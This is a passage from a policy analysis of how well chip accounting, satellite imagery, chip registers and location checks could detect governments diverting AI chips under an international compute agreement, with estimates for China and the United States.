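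Skew has a fairly small effect on the width of the combined range. The smuggling estimate has a long upper tail, while the estimate for Chinese-made chips extends further down than up. A rough method is to combine the lower halves of the three intervals separately from the upper halves. This gives a range from about 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e, or 435,000 below the central total and 921,000 above it. If the verifier sets the alarm at the bottom of this range, a loss of 435,000 has an even chance of detection. If the errors were symmetrical, the loss would have to be about 640,000 to have the same chance.

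A second ChinaTalk article estimated China's capacity from demand, by working out how much computing Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two estimates were made separately and compared only afterwards, so their agreement makes it less likely that the supply estimate has missed several million H100e in regular use. ChinaTalk says it would be shocked if the figure were accurate far beyond the right order of magnitude.

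The demand estimate includes chips rented abroad, so finding the stock inside China means subtracting them. Even if the demand estimate of 2.8 million were exactly right, the result would be uncertain because the interval for the rented chips is 1.2 million wide, almost as wide as the interval for the domestic stock. Combining this result with the independent estimate of the domestic stock would still leave a limit of nearly 900,000 H100e. The demand estimate would also miss unused chips, which a government preparing to break an agreement might well stockpile.

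An official Chinese speech, quoted in a reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article, comes close to a national declaration. It put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). An H100 performs about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers. The official figure is therefore equivalent to 1.6 million H100s if it assumes 16-bit numbers, which is inside the range of 1.4 to 2.7 million, or 0.8 million if it assumes 8-bit numbers, which is far below it. A verifier who didn't know the number format could not tell whether the declaration was reasonable or left out half the country's chips. Even with 16-bit numbers, a match would not be strong evidence of honesty, because a figure a million H100s higher would also have been within the range.

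These estimates all describe the end of 2025, and China has acquired many chips since then. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, or about 660,000 in the first nine months if production is steady. Legal imports have added little. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s, each equal to one H100e, entered mainland China after the United States began to allow their sale in December 2025.

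Smuggling is again the largest unknown. Grunewald cites a press report, based on two unnamed sources, that a single network moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025 was 466,000 chips, so that network would account for about half of the total if it operated only in those years. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article from December, that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At Epoch AI's watts per chip for CoreWeave, 1.5 GW would run about 1.0 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 1.8 million H100e if they were all B200s.

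With these additions, China would have had between 3.1 and 3.9 million H100e by autumn 2026, before counting any new chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors. If the estimate is still as uncertain in percentage terms as ChinaTalk's, the limit has risen to between 2.2 and 2.7 million. SemiAnalysis has private supply chain data and might be able to give a narrower range, but its public evidence is largely trade statistics, and some of it is hard to interpret. For example, China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there, but Nanos and colleagues acknowledge the same innocent explanations that apply to the Malaysian gap.

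### The United States

If the 72% share that Epoch AI gives for the United States also held at the end of 2025, the country had about 14.5 million H100e. An interval around this estimate is harder to calculate because Epoch AI published the share as a single figure. Each percentage point of error in the share changes the estimate by about 200,000 H100e.

Some lower limits are still possible. If 72% of Google's TPUs are in the United States, the uncertainty in Google's total alone sets the limit at about 1.0 million H100e. A fuller calculation needs an invented interval. Suppose the American share could be anywhere from 67% to 77%, which is a width of 2.0 million H100e. The American part of the 3.0 million world limit is another 2.2 million. Together,

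√(2.0² + 2.2²) = 3.0 million H100e

or about a fifth of the stock. In percentage terms this would be a much better account than China's, because smuggled imports are not a serious problem for the United States. In absolute terms it could hide more than twice as much.

The companies that own most of these chips know where they are but don't publish a breakdown by country, so outsiders can't replace the invented interval with one based on data.

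Smuggling creates the opposite problem for the United States, whose records may include chips that have secretly left the country. Nanos and colleagues believe that more of the restricted chips in China were re-exported from the United States than from anywhere else. If 40% of the 1.5 GW of restricted chips in China came from the United States and the exports went unrecorded, a count of American chips would fall 400,000 to 700,000 H100e short of the records even if the government had diverted nothing. An inspector could not tell from the total whether the state or a private smuggler was responsible.

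Such errors matter less to an analyst comparing the two countries' capabilities than to a treaty inspector checking an inventory. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects that in 2027 installed computing capacity in the United States will be seven times the capacity available to Chinese firms if Washington takes a transactional approach to China, or twelve times if it tightens its controls and enforces them. At the end of 2025 the ratio was about five, based on 14.5 million H100e for the United States and 2.8 million for China, including rented chips. Removing a million H100e from the American total would lower the ratio only from 5.2 to 4.8.

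### Percentages of a growing stock

Analysts could keep their percentage errors constant and still lose track of more chips every year, because the total is growing. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's estimates of 20 million H100e sold and 16 million in operation imply sales of about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025. At this growth rate, the next three quarters would add 5.0, 6.3 and 8.0 million, bringing the total to almost 40 million by the end of September 2026. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, which leads to nearly the same figure.

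The table applies a constant interval width of 15% to this projection. The last column gives the maximum width at which a diversion of 10,000 H100e would be detectable.

| Date | World stock (H100e) | Limit at 15% | Width needed to detect 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 20 million | 3.0 million | 0.05% |
| September 2026 | 40 million | 5.9 million | 0.025% |
| June 2027 | 78 million | 11.8 million | 0.013% |

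The June 2027 row assumes that growth won't slow, which is far from certain, but most of the increase up to September 2026 has already happened. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, worth about 2 million H100e. If the estimates for these chips are as uncertain as those for older TPUs and the errors are shared, that quarter's shipments raised the limit by 700,000 H100e.

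H100e may even understate the problem. Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips have improved in memory and communication as well as arithmetic. A missing H100e of new chips can therefore be more useful to whoever took it than a missing H100e of old ones. H100e can also understate the usefulness of some old chips with unusual designs. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at running trained models.

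### What could stay hidden

Proposed AI agreements would regulate amounts of computing capacity far smaller than these limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in eight proposals, four of which give numbers. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring of any group of chips with the capacity of 16 H100s. Miotti and colleagues would require licenses for systems from 10¹⁷ operations per second and ban those above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's thresholds are ten times higher. A rate of 10¹⁷ operations per second is about 50 H100e with 8-bit arithmetic, or about 100 if the proposals mean 16-bit arithmetic.

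The next table shows how well the Chinese account from the end of 2025, with its limit of 1.3 million H100e, would detect diversions of various sizes. The alarm has a 5% chance of sounding when nothing is missing.

| Amount diverted | H100e | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring threshold, Scher and colleagues | 16 | 5.0% |
| Licensing threshold, Miotti and colleagues | 50 | 5.0% |
| Licensing threshold, Aguirre | 500 | 5.0% |
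| Ban, Miotti and colleagues | 5,000 | 5.1% |
| Smallest site that satellites reliably detect | 10,000 | 5.3% |
| Ban, Aguirre | 50,000 | 6.5% |
| Largest AI data centre in September 2024 | 100,000 | 8% |
| Largest AI data centre in mid-2026 | 700,000 | 56% |

The account is practically useless for detecting diversions at any of the proposed thresholds. A country could remove enough chips for the world's largest data centre of 2024, which Epoch AI identifies as xAI's Colossus 1, and raise the chance of an alarm by only three percentage points. The verifier has a better than even chance of detecting a diversion only if the number of chips removed is comparable to that in the largest sites of 2026.

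Some proposals also limit the total number of operations used to train a model, and the hidden chips could exceed those limits quickly. If chips achieve 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take 12 days to perform 10²² operations, the point at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring a training run. The highest threshold for a ban in the four proposals is 10²⁷ operations, which would take 100,000 H100e about six months and 1.3 million H100e 15 days. The 15 days is a minimum, because few diverters could connect that much hardware into one working cluster. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

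Satellite images would reveal some of the chips missing from the accounts. A site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat, which operators usually remove with cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100e looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

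The 10,000 figure is based on a single image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites, with none between 3.2 and 10 MW, are too few to locate the detection limit precisely. Better methods may well find smaller sites. But nobody had tried to hide these buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out.

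Size also determines how many innocent buildings inspectors would have to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, though it probably misses many in China. Inspectors could visit all of these, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100e, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity.

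To run 1.3 million H100e at sites below the satellite limit, a country would need about 130 sites and roughly 1.3 GW of power. It would have to keep every site secret, and one defector or unusual electricity bill could expose the scheme. A diversion as large as the accounting limit is therefore risky for reasons unrelated to chip accounting. A diverter would probably prefer to take tens of thousands of H100e, which would fit in a few disguised buildings and still far exceed most of the proposed thresholds. Chip accounts are almost no help in detecting a diversion of that size.

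### How far to trust the intervals

These limits arguably treat opinions as measurements. At a nuclear plant, operators can measure the same tank repeatedly and calculate sigma from how much the results vary. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI instead choose a plausible range for each uncertain input, often by judgement, and combine the ranges by computer. The 5% false alarm rate therefore reflects the analysts' own uncertainty rather than how often an honest country would set off the alarm, and it is too weak a basis on its own for accusing a government of cheating.

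The objection is right, but the errors found so far suggest that the true limits are higher. Epoch AI's estimates for Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Nvidia's Blackwells were both off by more than it had thought likely. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment became public. If one court case can move the median by 30%, the simulation mostly reflects what journalists and prosecutors have happened to uncover. Intervals 50% wider than ChinaTalk's would raise the Chinese limit from 1.3 to 1.9 million H100e.

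The intervals could also be too wide, and ChinaTalk's total shows how. Halving all three intervals would lower the limit to about 640,000 H100e, still 64 times the size of the smallest site that satellites reliably detect.

Intelligence agencies are a better reason to doubt the figures. They can intercept messages, recruit employees and buy commercial data, and ChinaTalk hopes that the American government secretly maintains a credible estimate. Suppose an agency could narrow the interval for smuggled chips by three-quarters and the one for Chinese-made chips by half. The limit would be

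√(175² + 270² + 288²) = 432

or 432,000 H100e. That would be an impressive improvement, and it would make a very large diversion much harder to hide. To detect 10,000 H100e in a stock of 1.82 million, however, the agency would need a sigma of about 0.17%. The IAEA expects 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, where operators weigh the material and inspectors can check the scales. No agency is likely to match that from outside the country.

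Governments' public figures don't suggest that they are close to a national total precise enough to detect a small diversion. The US Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 was a quarter of Epoch AI's, although the two may have counted different things. Agencies are more likely to succeed by finding a particular warehouse or shipment than by improving the national total. A tip about one warehouse can lead them to 10,000 hidden H100e even while the total remains uncertain by a million. The verifier may then have to persuade other governments without revealing the source, and would need a right to inspect the site.

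## How far registers and physical counts could lower the limit

The companies that make, sell and run the chips handle each one individually, so they could get sigma down to 0.17% of a country's chips, which no outside agency is likely to do. A chip register would combine their records into one list of every chip's serial number, owner and location, and its keepers would update it whenever a chip moved.

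### What a register would record

The designers of a register first have to decide which object carries the identity.

| Unit | Usual contents | What a count of these units can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Package | One accelerator with its memory | Very little, but reading a label may mean opening the server |
| Board | One or more packages | A package replaced with a dummy |
| Server | Often eight accelerators | Missing or swapped boards |
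| Rack | Up to 72 accelerators | Missing or half-empty servers |

The package is the safest unit to count, because nobody can easily separate the processor from its memory and still have a working chip. Boards and servers are easier to count, but chips are also easier to remove from them. A good register would record all four levels, so that inspectors could count racks on most visits and open a few to check the packages inside.

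Each transfer needs two entries, one from the seller and one from the buyer. Between the two entries, the register lists the chip as in transit. The serial numbers on the two lists have to match as well as the totals, because a swap leaves the totals unchanged. Suppose a server maker ships 1,000 chips and the buyer confirms 1,000, but 12 of the serial numbers the buyer recorded are not on the seller's list. Someone may have swapped 12 new chips for old ones on the way.

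*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often it is resold. The report was written for export controls, but a treaty register would need the same arrangement because chips often change hands several times.

Once inspectors have counted a data centre, seals and cameras can keep the count valid. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose cameras mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. A data centre with 20,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 278 racks. If inspectors seal every rack, they need to recount only those with broken seals on the next visit. However, technicians have to open racks for repairs. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama training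 run, a site of this size would have about six chip failures a day. Many would not require opening a rack, but the seals would still not stay intact for long. Inspectors would need a log of every opening and a camera recording to check it against.

### From estimates to a register

The example of the country with 2,000,000 chips shows how much each improvement in the records could lower the limit. All the standard deviations are invented, though the 7% for sales matches the gap between Epoch AI's model and Nvidia's disclosure.

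With only public estimates, the number of chips sold has a sigma of 7%, or 140,000 chips. Uncertainty about the share that ended up in this country adds an independent 5%, or 100,000 chips. The combined sigma is about 172,000 chips.

Next, suppose every large company declares how many chips it has at each site, so nobody has to guess prices or locations any more. The remaining errors come from chips that both an owner and a renter report (10,000), small owners who don't report (8,000), deliveries around the date of the count (6,000) and failures that nobody logged (5,000). Together they give a sigma of 15,000.

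With a full register, the clerks' mistakes from the earlier example contribute an uncertainty of 141 chips. Chips that inspectors fail to read contribute 200, badly recorded repairs 150 and misdated deliveries 100. Combined in quadrature, these give a sigma of about 304 chips.

| Basis of the account | Sigma | Smallest detectable diversion | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public estimates | 172,000 | 566,000 | 28% |
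| Company declarations | 15,000 | 49,000 | 2.5% |
| Full register and count | 304 | 1,000 | 0.05% |

Company declarations would account for most of the absolute reduction in the limit, and a government could demand them within months. They are also the records most prone to systematic error. Epoch AI's double-counting of Oracle's chips alone amounted to 5% of its world total, twice the limit in the table's second row.

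A full register also allows inspectors to check a sample instead of counting everything. They pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If M of the country's N chips are missing, the number they must check for a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip is about

n = N × [1 − 0.05^(1/M)]

| Chips missing, out of 2,000,000 | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 |
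| 100 | 59,000 |
| 16 | 341,000 |

Inspectors could find 1,000 missing chips with modest effort, but to find 16, the size of the smallest group that some proposals would monitor, they would have to check one in every six chips in the country. Chips probably go missing a whole server at a time, so inspectors should check one chip in each of many servers instead of every chip in a few.

Sampling works well only if the register is already accurate. In the example, 1% of the records are wrong, and half of those list a chip that does not exist. A sample of 6,000 would include about 30 records of nonexistent chips, but only three of diverted chips if 1,000 had been diverted. Comparing the register with the manufacturers' lists would remove most of the records of nonexistent chips before anyone visited a site, since a mistyped serial number usually matches no chip ever made.

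### Errors that would remain

Sigma covers honest mistakes, but some of the remaining errors would be deliberate or would always run in the same direction.

**Duplicate and false identities.** An operator could copy a declared chip's label onto a dummy and send the real chip elsewhere, or truck the same 5,000 chips from one data centre to the next ahead of the inspectors. Visiting several sites on the same day would stop inspectors from counting the same chips twice. To detect copied labels, inspectors could send each chip an electronic challenge that it answers using a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place.

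If 3% of the chips need replacing each year, workshops handle 60,000 replacements. If they record every new chip but forget to remove 1% of the broken ones from the books, the recorded inventory becomes too high by another 600 chips each year. This error alone exceeds the alarm threshold of 500 in the first year, and it grows every year until somebody corrects it.

The register would list the serial numbers of chips in transit to a buyer, but not the chips' exact locations. A diverter could leave stolen chips marked as in transit, so the register needs a deadline after which any chip not confirmed as delivered counts as missing.

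A government that controls both the register and the companies could delete 5,000 chips from every domestic record, but if the chips were imported, the foreign manufacturer would still have their serial numbers. A country that makes its own chips, as China does, could also leave some off the manufacturer's list. Inspectors would then have to watch the factory's final test, because comparing memory and packaging use with reported chip output is far too imprecise to reveal a few thousand extra chips.

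### Chips sold before the register

A register started in 2027 would cover new chips from the factory onwards, but tens of millions of H100e would already be in use or in storage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for finding them. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would require owners to declare any set of chips totalling more than 16 H100e. One server with eight B200s (about 20 H100e) would have to be declared, but two servers with eight H100s each (exactly 16 H100e) would not.

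Owners first declare their chips, and authorities then check the declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Authorities visit any buyer who appears in the records but declared nothing. They also interview the people who built a data centre, sold its hardware or maintain its cooling, since these people know that it exists. Scher and colleagues would also pay owners to hand over chips, reward whistleblowers and run sting operations against black-market dealers. Governments would buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, which would make it harder for an owner to explain a missing chip by claiming that it broke and was thrown away.

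| Deadline | Clusters to have under monitoring | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100e | Inspectors go to the known large sites and stop chips leaving |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100e | Sales records, interviews, visits to unusual users of electricity |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100e | Purchases by start-ups and research groups; moving small clusters to secure sites |
| Year 2 | Above 16 H100e | Reporting, compensation, black-market monitoring |

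The plan starts with the largest clusters because a small number of sites hold most of the chips. The timetable still looks optimistic. It assumes that governments will have been tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before the treaty starts, but sales records often stop at the first buyer. Inspectors took about two years to account for South Africa's uranium, even though the country had one main plant and a helpful government. Guards posted at the gates on Day 1 would also be too late to stop a government from moving chips during negotiations.

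Suppose sellers' records for the example country list 2,000,000 chips. Owners declare 1,900,000 and prove that 40,000 were destroyed and 30,000 went abroad. The other 30,000 have serial numbers but no known location. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales data instead of all of it. Here 1.5% of the chips are untraceable, so tracing 200 random sales would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That would show that some chips are unaccounted for, but not whether they were diverted to a secret data centre or thrown away.

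If the 30,000 chips are hidden, no later balance will reveal them, because they are missing from both the opening declaration and every later count of the declared sites. The country's register could then be accurate enough to detect a diversion of 1,000 chips and still omit these 30,000.

Wear would eventually reduce the hidden stock. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about how long chips last, 30,000 new chips in constant use would fall to about 27,000 after three years, 15,000 after five and 3,000 after seven. Chips kept switched off in a warehouse would probably last longer.

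Smuggled chips would show up as missing from the recorded buyer's country only if that country had also joined and the manufacturers' lists covered the whole world.

### What existed in December 2026

The United States has parts of such a system for chips it exports, but no register. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, had no reliable way to know where chips went after the first export. US authorities have used cruder methods, such as secretly putting tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

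Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, comes closer to a register. A program that the customer installs on each server reports the chips inside to Nvidia and can confirm their identity cryptographically. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, which is under 1.5% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the company gave no starting date for the requirement and that the cryptographic check works only on Blackwells and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia's 4 million Hoppers would need some other check.

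Inventory software lists only enrolled chips, and a smuggler will not enrol any. CSET considers a "ping" more robust, in which a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a one-millisecond round trip means the reply came from within about 100 km. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't seem nearer than it is unless someone has copied its key to a device close to the server.

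According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy of chip location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A circle of that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, twice the area of Greater London. That is usually accurate enough to notice that a chip sold to Malaysia is in Shanghai, but not to distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one in the same city. The second case matters more under a treaty, because a government would probably hide chips on its own territory. Chips that are switched off also do not reply to the checks. If 1% of the example country's chips did not reply on a given day, inspectors would have 20,000 chips to ask about.

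CSET therefore recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads that pings produce, and warns that the limitations of location checks have had too little attention. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is more optimistic, finding that timing checks could run in software alone at fairly low cost and would work better alongside a central chip registry.

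Congress is close to requiring a check of this kind. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed adding it and two related bills to the annual defence bill (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, quoting Politico). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that his was the last approval the package needed from congressional leaders, who expected to publish the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but neither chamber had yet voted on this one.

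The details of the Chip Security Act could still change. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a security mechanism on exported chips. The options include on-site audits or inventories, but also location pings, so the law might not lead to any physical counts. Rehman objects that the text asks for "periodic" rather than random audits, which would give an operator time to move chips back before the auditors arrive. This is a good objection, and the Commerce Department could meet it by ordering visits at short notice.

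When senators introduced the bill in May 2025, it also required exporters to tell the government about any credible evidence of diversion or tampering, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes. Such a duty might have revealed the Megaspeed discrepancy sooner, but it depends on sellers looking for evidence that could lose them a customer.

Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would remove some legal imports, which are easy to count, and give buyers more reason to smuggle chips. Smuggling causes most of the error in accounts of China's chips.

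None of these measures would produce a national balance. They cover chips that leave the United States, but not the larger stock that stays there or the chips Huawei makes.

### Cost, secrecy and sovereignty

A physical count would cost little compared with the value of the chips. If reading one chip takes 30 seconds, counting 2,000,000 takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight inspectors. At $37,200 each, the chips would be worth $74 billion. Travel, cameras and interrupted computing would add to the cost, but probably not enough to make it large by comparison.

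Continuous tracking costs more. Semiconductor companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this practice expensive and open to abuse. CSET expects location checks to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the trade group's claim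 harder to defend.

Honest buyers also face delays. A new American rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a reseller with customers in Malaysia said buyers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, but that he was willing to adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if it helped them get approval. A register could reduce this burden if buyers with clean records got licences faster.

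Governments will worry more about secrecy. A full register would reveal where military and intelligence agencies keep their chips, and might give an enemy a list of targets. A country could commit to its register without disclosing it by adding a long random number to each entry, converting the result into a short digital fingerprint and handing over only the fingerprints. Inspectors would then choose some of the fingerprints at random, and the country would have to reveal the matching entries and show the chips. It couldn't rewrite an entry afterwards, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But the random numbers would also conceal duplicates, since a serial number listed twice would have two different fingerprints. Someone both sides trusted would still have to compare the full lists.

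Objections based on sovereignty are harder to resolve by technical means. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking at scale would need reliable international cooperation that does not exist, and that a chip's location means little unless we know who is using it. Both are fair criticisms of one country tracking chips in another. Under a treaty, each side would open its sites in exchange for access to the other's, and the register would record each chip's owner as well as its location. The register still would not show who rents the chips remotely, so an agreement would have to control use separately.

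### How much weight the accounts can bear

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They argue that secret sites may be hard to detect, and that improvements in training across distant sites will let many small data centres work as one large one. Chips, by contrast, come from a few factories that inspectors could monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden capacity would be the first part of verification to fail.

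These positions conflict less than they appear to. If the search is the weakest part, that is a reason to rely on it as little as possible. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves think tracking chips from the factory would make the search necessary only when a country joins. The remaining dispute is over how long chips from before that point will matter.

How much a register of new chips helps depends on how fast the world's stock grows. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year under the agreement, chips older than the register would make up 38% of it after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. The register would soon cover nearly all chips, and a hidden cluster of old ones would be a steadily smaller share of the stock. If the agreement stopped chip production, old chips would remain the entire stock, and the agreement's success would depend on the opening declaration until they wore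 out. A register of new chips would therefore help the strictest agreements least. They would need the most thorough search at the start, and probably a period of several years in which governments assumed that some chips were still hidden.

### When chips are missing

If inspectors find 1,200 fewer chips than the example country's register lists, the gap exceeds the alarm threshold of 500 and they have to investigate. The alarm alone is not evidence of cheating, and inspectors should start with the explanations that are easiest to check.

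1. **Recount.** Inspectors return to the sites with the largest gaps, starting with racks whose seals are broken. They find 300 chips that the scanners missed.
2. **Check the records.** They compare the remaining 900 serial numbers with the lists of manufacturers, carriers and repair workshops. Of these, 400 are on their way between sites and 300 went back to the factory under warranty.
3. **Visit the last known sites.** For the other 200, inspectors examine maintenance logs and camera recordings, interview staff and ask to see any building to which a vehicle might have taken the chips.

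The pattern of losses can help show their cause. If the 200 chips had gone missing at random from 100 data centres of equal size, each centre would be missing about two, and there would be only about a 0.5% chance that at least one was missing ten or more. If all 200 were missing from neighbouring racks in one building, that would suggest theft or diversion, even though the national total was the same.

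The investigation needs a deadline. If the missing chips are Blackwells, they amount to about 500 H100e. At 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in 39 days, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. The dispute over the Tokai glove boxes took more than two years to resolve after it became public, and a chip inquiry at that pace would be too slow to be useful. Under an agreement with a threshold that strict, it would be reasonable to allow one week for the recount and records and two more for the visits, with the authority to inspect agreed in advance.

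An unexplained loss should not automatically count as a violation. Chips do get stolen, and a country that allowed every requested inspection may still not know where 200 of them went. Three findings would justify calling the loss a violation: the missing amount exceeds a limit set in the treaty, somebody acting for the government falsified the records, or the government refuses a visit that could settle the matter. Refusal is the most important in practice, because it is the only one a verifier can establish without finding the chips. Inspectors in North Korea, for example, knew which two sites they had not been allowed to see, although they never learned how much plutonium was missing.

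If the inquiry cannot account for the 200 chips, their serial numbers should go on a permanent list of missing chips. Writing them off as ordinary losses would let a country remove 200 chips every year, with the count of missing chips returning to zero each time. Chips on the list count towards the treaty limit, and manufacturers can check for their serial numbers when somebody sends in a chip for repair or requests a software update.
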